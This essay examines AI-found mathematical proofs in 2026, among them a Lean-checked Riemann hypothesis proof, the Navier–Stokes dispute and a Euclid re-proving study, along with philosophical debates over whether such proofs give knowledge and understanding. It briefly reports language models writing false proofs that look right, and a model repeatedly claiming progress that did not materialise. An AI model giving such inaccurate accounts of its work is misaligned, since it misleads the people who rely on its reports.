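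Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The two-line definition could also contain a mistake, but that is even less plausible because so many experts have studied it. Very few long proofs by people have had this much evidence for their correctness.

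### What experts have extracted so far

Four days after the release, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). People have learned something since, starting from a clue in Alpöge's note, where he calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov.

Stepanov worked on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns equations in arithmetic with remainders. Take $y^2=x^3+1$, keeping only remainders after division by 7. There are 7 possible values of $x$, and on average each should give about one solution, so we expect about 7 solutions, but there are 11. A theorem guarantees that for a prime $p$ the number of solutions to such an equation differs from $p$ by at most $2\sqrt p$, which is about 5.3 here. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it limits an error to roughly a square root.

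Stepanov's proof relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, even if we count each zero as many times as it is repeated. For example, $(x-1)^3(x-2)^3$ has degree 6 and two zeros, each counted three times. Stepanov constructed a polynomial for which every solution of the equation is a zero repeated $m$ times. If there are $N$ solutions, then $mN\le d$, so $N\le d/m$. The construction keeps $d$ small enough for this to be a good bound.

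We can detect repeated zeros of a polynomial by differentiating it, but we can't differentiate whole numbers, and they have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. The new proof uses divisibility instead. If a whole number is divisible by $2^{10}$ and less than 1,024 in size, it must be 0. The proof applies a far more elaborate version of this principle to automorphic forms, which are functions with a lot of symmetry. An operation called a theta lift turns one such form into another. The proof chains many theta lifts together, and each one increases the divisibility by an amount that depends on the error in counting primes.

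Let $R$ be that error and $m$ the number of lifts. The proof measures a kind of volume $V$ for a family of these forms and shows, roughly, that

$$H-\text{costs}\;\le\;\ln V\;\le\;H-mR+\text{costs}.$$

The main term $H$ is enormous, but it appears on both sides and cancels, so nobody has to calculate it. After that, $mR$ can't exceed the remaining terms. A longer chain multiplies the error $R$ by a larger $m$, but the remaining terms also grow, like $m^2$.

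A simplified model shows how a square root can come out of this. Suppose the costs add up to $x+m^2$. Then

$$R\le\frac{x}{m}+m .$$

For $x=10{,}000$, chains of 10 and 1,000 lifts both give a bound of 1,010, while a chain of 100 lifts, which is $\sqrt x$, gives 200. The real estimates are much harder, but Alpöge reports that Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt X$ for a sum over primes up to $X$, and asks "what else could it be?"

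So experts can now state a central idea of the proof, which is one sign of understanding. They are much further from knowing why the proof needs everything else in it. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist who looked at an AI-made breakdown of the code, thought the proof used basically all the number theory of the past fifty years.

The longer explanations also come largely from AI. McBurnett lists a 265-page account that Claude and two other AI systems wrote under Michael Rubinstein's direction, and a 73-page one that Claude drafted for Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. Adriazola's version states which steps are taken on trust. Lean doesn't check this prose, so a reader who believes one of these explanations relies more on AI systems than someone who believes only the theorem.

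The clearest case of people taking an idea from the work concerns another theorem. In a footnote to his note, Alpöge suggested a new proof of a famous result by Pierre Deligne, which greatly generalises the square-root law for equations with remainders. Someone then posted a more detailed version written by AI. Dingxin Zhang found that version poorly polished and rewrote it more clearly in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* (2026). Zhang claims no originality and treats only the simplest case, but says that it contains the heart of the argument and that readers should be able to adapt it. This shows that people have understood a new idea, but probably only in the simpler setting from which Alpöge and Claude started. It doesn't explain how the idea carries over to the primes.

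Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the main proof in two editions, one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Sutherland checked both. They use a newer version of Mathlib, however, and he notes that nobody has formally compared the underlying definitions. The company Axiom extended the method to the corresponding hypothesis for families of number fields, assuming three published theorems that it had not formalised. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

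Meanwhile, people can already use the theorem. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet $L$-functions* (2026) cites Alpöge's release and Sutherland's logs alongside older papers whose results assumed the hypothesis. Citing a log of computer checks in support of a theorem would have seemed strange a year earlier.

### Is such knowledge empirical?

The philosophical dispute began with the four-colour theorem. To prove it, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and proved that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one. They also showed that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would always extend to the whole map. So no counterexample exists. People can follow this plan, but checking the individual arrangements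 took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He thought proofs are normally surveyable, meaning that a competent person can follow and check them from beginning to end. Nobody had done this for the four-colour proof. Mathematicians accepted the computer's part because they believed that the program was correct and the machine had run it properly. These are facts about a physical object, and people learn them from experience. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept that mathematical knowledge can rest partly on empirical evidence, as knowledge in physics does.

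He illustrated this with a story about Simon, a Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Even if Simon is always right, a colleague who writes "Simon says" is relying on trust in Simon and has given no mathematical reason for the step.

One objection is that checking a proof by hand also relies on physical things. Someone who reaches page 100 trusts their memory that page 3 was correct, or trusts that the ink on page 3 has not changed. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that if using a computer makes a proof empirical, so does ordinary calculation. Paul Teller objected in the same year that surveyability matters to how people check a proof but isn't part of what makes something a proof. Both objections seem right, but they leave Tymoczko with a smaller claim that is hard to deny, which is that people usually see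 why each step follows when they read a proof but not when they read a computer's result.

Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious reply in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Knowledge is a priori if its justification doesn't depend on observation. Burge distinguished what justifies a belief from what makes it possible to have the belief. We need eyes to read a proof that there are infinitely many primes, but our eyesight isn't part of our justification for believing it. Burge thought something similar can hold when we rely on other people or on computers. In his view, we are entitled to accept what a seemingly rational source presents as true unless we have reason to doubt it. We don't first need evidence that the source is reliable. On this view, a person can learn the four-colour theorem from a computer and still know it a priori.

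Burge's reply is less convincing when there are reasons for doubt, and with language models there are many. They write false proofs that look right. A person who knows this can't simply accept a model's proof, and any evidence that restores trust in the model seems to be empirical.

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey addressed this problem in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), before the recent AI proofs. They agree with Burge about the four-colour theorem, because Appel and Haken's program automated a kind of reasoning that people do and understand. A language model, by contrast, is epistemically opaque, meaning that its users can't inspect or follow the steps that lead to its answer. Duede and Davey therefore deny that a model's output alone can give a priori knowledge of a theorem. But they argue that the output can give such knowledge when combined with a program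 that checks proofs the way people do, even if the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

This describes the Riemann case well. Nobody can follow how Claude found the proof, but belief in the theorem depends instead on kernels that apply a short list of logical rules, each of which a person can understand. Claude also wrote one of the kernels, con-leche, but a person wrote nanoda, so people don't have to trust an AI-written kernel to check an AI-written proof.

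Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, compares mathematicians before AI to a telescope and an astronomer in one. A person who relies on a Lean check is using an instrument and needs some reason to think it works. But a telescope gives evidence about distant objects that the astronomer can never fully reach, while Lean's kernel carries out the steps of the proof itself. We need physical evidence only that the machine carried them out correctly, and repeating the run on another machine tests this. Whether we call the resulting knowledge a priori or partly empirical makes little difference to how confident anyone should be.

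### How much experts already take on trust

Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis rely on testimony, and John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that experts often do too. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. The measurement took many years of combined work and several specialities, and no single author could have justified the whole result. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. He thought denying that anyone knew the result would mean giving up much of science.

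Mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups rely on one another's testimony in the same way. If they can know a theorem this way, relying on testimony can't be the problem with believing the Riemann hypothesis.

In Hardwig's example, though, someone on the team could explain each part of the evidence. No person yet knows the mathematical reasons behind long stretches of the Riemann proof, so trust in those stretches rests on a calculation that others can repeat. That calculation is probably better evidence that the theorem is true than an expert's word, because a doubter can rerun a kernel but not a referee's judgment. But it is much less useful for learning why the theorem is true, because there is no expert to ask.

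### Must a proof be intelligible?

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (Davey's co-author), responds to the November release. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, so mathematicians can grasp the ideas in them, pass those ideas on and build on them. They think proofs needed both qualities to justify mathematical beliefs in the appropriate way. A proof gives reasons that don't rest on testimony, because in principle one can "check a proof all by oneself".

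De Toffoli and Duede say that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation of how such proofs can still establish anything is that someone could in principle turn them into formal proofs, which makes formal proofs look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to ask what they want from a proof, and to adopt a different ideal.

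Their argument could mean that nobody knows the Riemann hypothesis to be true, or only that nobody understands why it is. If justification requires intelligibility, and the Lean code isn't intelligible, then belief in the hypothesis would seem to lack proper justification. That is very hard to accept, because it would mean that mathematicians are less justified in believing a theorem that several independent kernels have checked than one that two referees have read. It would also be hard to reconcile with Duede's work with Davey, in which a checked proof can give knowledge even if nobody can survey it.

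The argument is much stronger as a claim about understanding. Mathematicians want a proof to give them reasons they can explain and ideas they can use elsewhere, and a kernel's check doesn't provide these. We can accept that and still say that people know the theorem. Whether to call the Lean code a proof is largely a choice about words. Logicians have long used "proof" for any sequence of valid steps from axioms to a conclusion, while many mathematicians use it for something they can read.

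Whether the requirement also excludes long human proofs depends on who has to be able to check them. Probably nobody could check the classification of finite simple groups alone in a lifetime. If "in principle" means that the reader has unlimited time, a person could check the classification, but could also check 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 140 years at a line a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

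De Toffoli and Duede could say that the community has to be able to check the proof, since they describe trust in proofs as something mathematicians build together over time. The classification would pass this test because specialists can explain its plan and most of its parts, but the Riemann code of 20 November would fail. This seems to be the best version of their view, but it means the code can become a proof later without any change in the logic. At a line a minute, someone could read the compact edition in about eight months, although many lines would take far longer to understand. If experts work through it next year, people will understand the theorem better, but it would be odd to say that nobody had proved it until then.

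Brian Conrad of Stanford University told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that Alpöge didn't fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagrees. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away instead, and says Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Persiflage ends the post with "Now the work on RH can begin," and still tells students that understanding is the goal.

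A rival claim shows why a readable proof still has to be checked. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil drew attention to a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the hypothesis without AI. He had written it in ordinary mathematical prose that people could read and discuss. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so it assumes what it sets out to prove. De Toffoli and Duede never suggest that readable arguments are always correct. But the text that nobody could read would have been a far better choice for a mathematician who had to rely on one of the two in late November.

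### Did anyone digest the earlier computer proofs?

People have had fifty years to digest the proof of the four-colour theorem. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a new proof, having tried to read Appel and Haken's and given up, partly because even the sections meant for human readers were too complicated. Their proof follows the same plan with 633 arrangements, and the part that people have to check is much simpler. It also led to a faster way of colouring maps. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant, which removed most of the remaining doubts about the computer calculations.

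The signs of understanding are mixed. Experts can state the key idea, simplify the proof and teach its plan to students. But they still can't say why the theorem is true without pointing to hundreds of separate cases, and nobody has found a proof that a person could check by hand. Mathematicians have still been able to use the theorem. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas proved an important case of a more general conjecture about colouring networks. They relied on the fact that four colours are enough, and didn't need to know why.

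The Kepler conjecture had a similar history. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer files. Hales planned to reduce the problem, which involves infinitely many spheres, to a long but finite list of local arrangements, and to use a computer to rule out any that might be too dense. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales was not satisfied with 99%, so he led the project that produced the formal proof, finished in 2014.

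People did learn from this proof. While preparing the formal version, Hales's team found simplifications, including Christian Marchal's better way of dividing up space. Hales and Sean McLaughlin also used similar methods to prove a related conjecture about the smallest cell that can surround a sphere in a packing. But the proof still has a long list of cases, and the most admired later advance on sphere packing didn't come from it. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska used completely different ideas to solve the problem in eight dimensions, with a short proof that experts could read within days. Her method doesn't seem to work in three dimensions.

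In both precedents, people devised the plan and gave the computer the cases. They understood the plan from the start, and they never worked through only the routine checking, which may contain no further idea. With the Riemann hypothesis, Claude supplied much of the plan as well, so mathematicians began with less understanding. But the length of this proof doesn't seem to come from thousands of similar cases. It took about twenty years to cut the four-colour list to a third of its size, while Sernau's team cut the Riemann code to less than half a per cent of its original length in five days. Much of what the team removed was probably redundant, so this is weak evidence of understanding, though it makes it more likely that the Riemann proof will eventually be short enough for people to read.

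## Does a machine that finds a proof understand it?

No person, including Alpöge, fully understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day it was released. Claude had worked out much of the argument, so perhaps it understood the proof. People who judge understanding by what a system can do tend to find this plausible. Others, who think it matters how the system does it or whether it has a mind, are more doubtful.

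### The case for yes

If understanding mathematics consists of abilities, as Avigad thinks, we can look for the same signs in a machine as in a person. AI systems already show several of them. OpenAI's model found the unit distance construction, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as surprising and missed by experts. People using Mythos then obtained a variant that needs less number theory. Models can also explain mathematics. Hadari and Koberda mention mathematicians who say chatbots sometimes explain a paper better than its authors do. The newsletter writer Alberto describes a long exchange in which Tao used GPT-5.6 to help make sense of the Jacobian counterexample.

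Sceptics can reply that a model gets these abilities from training on an enormous amount of mathematics by people who did understand it. The mathematician Nestor Guillen regards language models as cultural technologies. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), he suggests that mathematicians should take an insightful output as "a source of communal pride". On this view, the insight in a model's proof belongs largely to the community whose work the model was trained on.

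But people also learn from what others have written. We credit a student with understanding complex numbers if they read about them and then use them on a new problem. The infinite towers of number fields in the unit distance proof were decades old, but nobody had combined them with Erdős's grid, so the model can't have looked the combination up.

Hadari and Koberda doubt that a language model is a single agent, since its many conversations don't form one continuous life. A new run of the model that proved a theorem may have no information about the proof. Most later attempts to get a proof of Erdős problem 1196 from chatbots failed. So it is safer to credit understanding to a particular run of a model, with its working available, than to the model in general.

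### The case for no

One argument that a machine doesn't understand the proofs it finds is that understanding requires consciousness. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for answering notes in Chinese. The rules are so good that people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers. The person still doesn't understand the notes, and Searle concluded that a computer following such rules wouldn't either. Critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the person, who is only one part of it, doesn't.

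Hadari and Koberda accept part of Searle's idea. They think understanding is always directed at something, and that well-organised information by itself is not. But they leave open whether an AI system could have this directedness, and nobody knows how to find out. Mathematicians have never needed to settle this question about one another. They judge whether a colleague understands a proof by asking questions about it, and they take the colleague's consciousness for granted.

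Weatherall and Wolfson give an argument that doesn't depend on consciousness. Early in 2026, before the results described here, they imagined AI systems whose definitions, conjectures and proofs read just like a mathematician's. The first problem they saw was that mathematicians' interests change as they learn, while a language model predicts text from what people have already written. People could correct for this by telling the system what they now find interesting. But they argued that the system would still be producing its conjectures for the wrong reasons. It would produce them because they resemble what mathematicians write, whereas mathematicians ask new questions because they have understood something about old ones.

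They concluded that no amount of simulating mathematicians' text can do the cognitive work of reasoning, "even if the simulated material is indistinguishable" from what mathematicians write. They considered the simulated text "essentially sterile" and thought it contributes to mathematics only when it makes a reader think.

One objection to their view is that it is untestable. If a machine's answers could be as good as a mathematician's without counting as evidence of understanding, no examination of those answers could show that the view is wrong. The best defence is that identical answers can be produced in different ways. Two students can hand in the same proof when one worked it out and the other copied it, and we can investigate how each of them got it. Researchers can also investigate how a language model arrives at its answers.

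The defence works, but only by moving the question from the text to the process that produced it, where the argument is weaker. The argument assumes that the machine merely simulates text, which is the point in dispute. Language models start learning by predicting text, but Alberto points out that developers also reward them for correct answers in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A system rewarded for correct answers may have to learn more than how mathematicians write. Weatherall and Wolfson are right that convincing text doesn't prove understanding, but they haven't shown that the system that found the unit distance construction wasn't reasoning.

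### How AI proofs differ from human ones

There is some evidence that the machines work differently from people. Timothy Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by first studying how people do it. Gowers (2026) accepts in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that language models can now prove such theorems without any of the group's insights.

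Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, measured one difference by having AI systems re-prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Euclid starts from definitions, five postulates and five "common notions", such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Each proof may use these and any earlier proposition, so we can list what it relies on. Li and colleagues compared the lists for the AI proofs with the references in Thomas Heath's English translation.

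Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. A separate copy of the model worked on each proposition, given the statement and everything it was allowed to cite, but not Heath's proof. Another AI system then checked the results, and two human experts reviewed all the proofs it had marked as wrong and a sample of those it had classified as using a different approach from Heath's. Opus made 26 errors in 1,395 proofs and later corrected them. The checker found no errors in the two newer models' proofs.

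To compare two proofs, Li and colleagues divided the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of four items, so they score 0.5. On average, two Opus proofs of the same proposition scored about 0.68, while an Opus proof and Heath's scored about 0.37. We would expect proofs by the same model to be similar, but proofs by different models were also generally closer to one another than to Heath's.

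| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a proof, in words | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Citations to definitions, postulates and common notions | 13% | about 40% | 40% | 47.5% |
| Proofs that take a different route from Heath's | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

Li and colleagues call the AI style "building from the ground up". Part of the difference is probably that they told the models to list everything they used, while Heath often leaves a definition or common notion unstated. But even among citations to earlier propositions, the models cited ones from further back than Heath did. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

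The most extreme example is Proposition 5.18, where the AI proof and Heath's have no citations in common. The proposition is that if $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$, then $a+b$ is to $b$ as $c+d$ is to $d$. Heath's proof supposes that this is false and uses three earlier theorems to derive a contradiction. The AI proof goes back to Euclid's definition of equal ratios. According to this definition, $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$ if, for all positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$, $ma$ is greater than, equal to or less than $nb$ exactly when $mc$ is greater than, equal to or less than $nd$. In modern notation, we can argue from the definition as follows. If $n$ is greater than $m$, then

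$$m(a+b)>nb \iff ma>(n-m)b \iff mc>(n-m)d \iff m(c+d)>nd,$$

and the same steps work with "equal to" or "less than". If $n$ is at most $m$, then $m(a+b)$ is always greater than $nb$, and $m(c+d)$ is always greater than $nd$.

This argument arguably explains more than Euclid's. Adding $b$ to $a$ only replaces $n$ by $n-m$, and the definition already covers every whole number. It also avoids Euclid's unproved assumption that for any three magnitudes there is a fourth that completes the proportion. The mathematician Robert Simson complained about this gap in the eighteenth century.

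A proof that starts from the definitions need not show less understanding. Li and colleagues suggest that people cite established theorems to save effort, which a model has less need to do. But readers then have to follow longer chains of small steps. The results are also evidence that the models weren't reciting proofs from memory. Heath's translation was almost certainly in their training data, but fewer than one in twenty of the Opus proofs had the same citations as his. However, the *Elements* is elementary mathematics, and Heath is only one human author, whose proofs might also differ a good deal from another person's.

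### What language models are good at

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, looked at research mathematics instead. He wrote in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. Most of the famous AI results up to then were examples or counterexamples, including those for the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, and he asked whether language models are especially good at proving that something exists.

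He doubted it, partly because proving almost any theorem involves a search for something. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this means that there is a number $N$ beyond which every odd number is such a sum, but nobody would call the theorem an example. Proving a general theorem also requires finding things along the way, such as an intermediate property that links the assumption to the conclusion.

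Gowers's explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make a huge number of failed attempts. This suits problems where the best method is to try many fairly standard ideas until one works. People can't try that many ideas, so they develop what he calls a "nose" for which approaches are worth pursuing.

A rough calculation shows why it matters to have a sense of which steps are promising. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten plausible options at each, so there are $10^{20}$ possible routes. A machine that works a million times as fast as a person can search only six steps deeper in the same time. Someone who can reliably discard eight of the ten options at every step has only $2^{20}$ routes left, or about a million.

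Gowers had two kinds of evidence that models were weaker at this. Experts were often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decided that a suitable person could have found it with one small hint. In his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, the model often suggested approaches that sounded promising until he thought about them. It would also claim to have reduced a problem to a narrower one, but this impressed him less after five such claims had led to no progress. He thought that models learn little about choosing an approach from published proofs, because authors leave out their failed attempts.

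If Gowers is right, a model could find a proof with less understanding than a person would need to find it. But he admitted that this is hard to test, because a deep idea that a model produces may have come from the literature. He also expected models to improve quickly and did not claim that they would never develop mathematical intuition.

Gowers said he would be convinced by an AI proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 cap set proof did and that came to seem natural afterwards. A cap set is a collection of points, each given by a list of 0s, 1s and 2s, with no three in a line. The 2016 proof was short and unexpected, and it gave a far better limit on the size of such sets. Other mathematicians soon used its method elsewhere.

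The Riemann proof goes some way towards this. It proves a general statement about every non-trivial zero rather than giving a counterexample, and nobody finds a chain of theta lifts by accident. It is still unclear whether the proof will come to seem natural. Alpöge also chose the two ideas to combine and the setting in which to try them, so some of the judgement about what to try was his.

### Evidence beyond finding proofs

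*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) lists ten criteria for a system that does mathematics by itself. Besides proving theorems, it should propose definitions, select the few results worth reporting, explain why it selected them, and plan a research programme. It would be harder to dismiss a system that did all this as merely searching quickly through known results.

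AI systems can pose new problems, but there is little sign yet of important ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that they sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with little human help. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes an AI agent that produced 665 problems in differential geometry. Many were new to experts, who thought they had research value, but the paper calls them "not so exciting" and says that none resembled the Poincaré conjecture. That is a harsh standard, since hardly any mathematician has posed a problem like it. Weatherall and Wolfson recall that the conjecture grew out of a false claim by Poincaré, and that it took decades of work to show how fruitful it was.

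Larger systems have since produced many more theorems, but Hadari and Koberda ask "Where are the conjectures?", repeating a criticism of OpenAI's October release. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects finding promising questions and supplying key ideas to remain essential human work, according to a summary quoted by Tao (2026). The expectation about key ideas already looks doubtful after the unit distance result.

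Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI's achievements don't show that it can invent new concepts and theories. Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, agreed in August that models had not yet done so, but guessed that they would "sooner rather than later". Models may not have invented theories partly because people haven't asked them to. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) points out that nobody designed the proof-finding systems to develop theories, whereas a newer framework, AI Co-Mathematician, includes theory building.

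The Riemann proof is another case where a flat denial is risky, because its way of replacing repeated zeros with divisibility could grow into a theory, though it may take years to tell. Hadari and Koberda cite David Kazhdan's Property (T), which at first looked like an obscure technical condition but later had consequences in many areas. Kazhdan didn't spell out in his original paper how much it would explain.

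In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested whether a language model can tell which theorems mathematicians value. Contributors to Mathlib mark some theorems as the main results of a file. Gangloff asked Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, to rate theorems from their statements alone. In pairs of one marked and one unmarked theorem from the same subfield, the model rated the marked one higher 76% of the time. A simple statistical formula using features such as the length of the statement and the proof did so 78% of the time. When the model was also given the proofs, it did about as well as the formula.

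Nobody thinks the formula understands mathematics, so this test reveals little about understanding. A better test would be to give a current model several unpublished proofs of the same theorem and ask it which is best and why. There is little evidence on how well models can do this, apart from impressions such as Gowers's.

Weatherall and Wolfson allow that an AI system could one day write textbooks and answer questions about its own theorems, much as a good teacher would. Some people report that chatbots explain certain papers better than the authors do, which suggests that this is already happening on a small scale. But these reports are anecdotes, and readers can feel enlightened by a bad explanation. It would be more convincing if a model explained one new proof to a student and to a specialist, and both could then solve problems they couldn't solve before.

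On the ability account, these tests are evidence that some AI systems now understand some of the mathematics they produce, in the sense that they can explain it and use it on new problems. The evidence that they can tell which questions and ideas matter is much weaker. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can accept all this and still deny that these systems understand their proofs.

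### Understanding that people cannot share

A machine might understand a proof but be unable to explain it to anyone. The ability account allows for this, since explaining is only one ability among several. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) considers proofs so alien and tangled that no human could understand them in a lifetime. Hadari and Koberda compare an intelligence that produces such proofs to the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which scientists spend decades observing and cataloguing without understanding it.

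Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't make up for their own lack of understanding by asking a machine for answers, because people who lack crucial understanding can't figure out what they need to know. For example, if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis using divisibility, anyone who knew the hypothesis was true could ask what follows from it, but only someone who knew how the proof worked would think to ask whether divisibility could help with a different problem. The machine could suggest this itself, and people could use the resulting theorem, but they would then depend on the machine to choose the questions as well as answer them.

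The same difficulty can arise with people. A reviewer asked Weatherall and Wolfson to compare a well-written AI proof with the work of a lone genius who solves the same problem and never tells anyone. They agreed that the AI proof would be worth more to mathematics, because mathematics is a group activity.

No AI result so far clearly contains an idea that people cannot grasp. AI proofs have been hard to understand mostly because they are long and badly written, and experts have made progress on both problems. The Riemann proof comes closest, but people have had only two weeks to study it. If experts still couldn't explain it after years of serious work, that would be some evidence of an understanding beyond their reach. But it would be hard to rule out that the unexplained part of the proof contains no further ideas.

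## Why do mathematicians disagree about these results?

Mathematicians had argued about AI all year, but the argument became a public dispute during one week in September 2026. On Monday the 7th, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released results on the equations of fluid flow. On Tuesday, OpenAI announced that its own system had gone further and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. By Friday, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had signed a declaration against the AI companies' race to solve famous problems. The people involved disagreed about who deserved credit for the proof and whether mathematics was better off for having it, though few thought it was wrong.

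### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid such as water:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f .$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point and $p$ is the pressure. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right-hand side adds up the effects of pressure differences, friction inside the fluid (with strength $\nu$) and an external force $f$, such as gravity. Without friction, we get the Euler equations.

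The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts think of this as a question about fluids without an external force. But under the official wording, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, a proof that the equations blow up with some external force also counts, and OpenAI proved this version.

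When the equation includes a force $f$, we can pick any flow that reaches infinite speed and choose $f$ to make the two sides equal. But $f$ will normally become infinite too, and the rules require it to stay smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to attack this difficulty, and Tao (2026) outlined their method on Mastodon. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, fine ripple in one place. The existing flow makes the ripple grow exponentially until it dominates, and that ripple then makes an even finer one grow in the same way. The stages get shorter, so infinitely many of them can fit into a finite time, just as $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots$ adds up to 1. In earlier work, the force the method required was not completely smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster made it smooth for the Euler equations and several related ones, with considerable help from AI.

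*难评！OpenAI刚官宣的NS方程大突破，被数学家手撕了* (闻乐, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents then worked on the full problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The table shows who contributed what.

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The method of building a blow-up with a force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with related work by Fan Zheng |
| A smooth force for the Euler equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster, using AI |
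| A smooth force for the Navier–Stokes equations | An internal OpenAI model |
| The formal proof of the Navier–Stokes result | GPT-6 Astra |
| A proof that this method can't work without the force | Three mathematicians, nine days after OpenAI's announcement |

The last result disappointed people who had hoped to extend OpenAI's proof, because it shows that the blow-up disappears without the force and that the force has to be unlike anything in nature. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett in September that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but not "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations". In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists it alongside the Riemann hypothesis among the Millennium problems solved in 2026.

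### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress in the week before its announcement and then used their method on the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the pair's work had influenced the company's. He said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by completely different means. Its Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to theirs. Bubeck said OpenAI developed that proof over the weekend, which by Buckmaster's account was after the company had heard of the pair's progress. But Bubeck insisted, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models."

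Torres (2026) summarises two further complaints from Buckmaster in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science. Buckmaster had used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and asked whether his private sessions could have shaped the company's proof. He also says that Bubeck proposed on 6 September that he write up the Navier–Stokes result as its only author, leaving out Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. OpenAI denies the allegations about where its proof came from.

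The similarity between the two proofs doesn't show how OpenAI found its own. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, so two groups could have started from it separately. OpenAI could also have learned where to look from news that somebody had made the method work, even if nobody there saw any of the proof. To find out, an outsider would need the company's prompts, its training data and the times of its runs. Lean can't answer this question, as the mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

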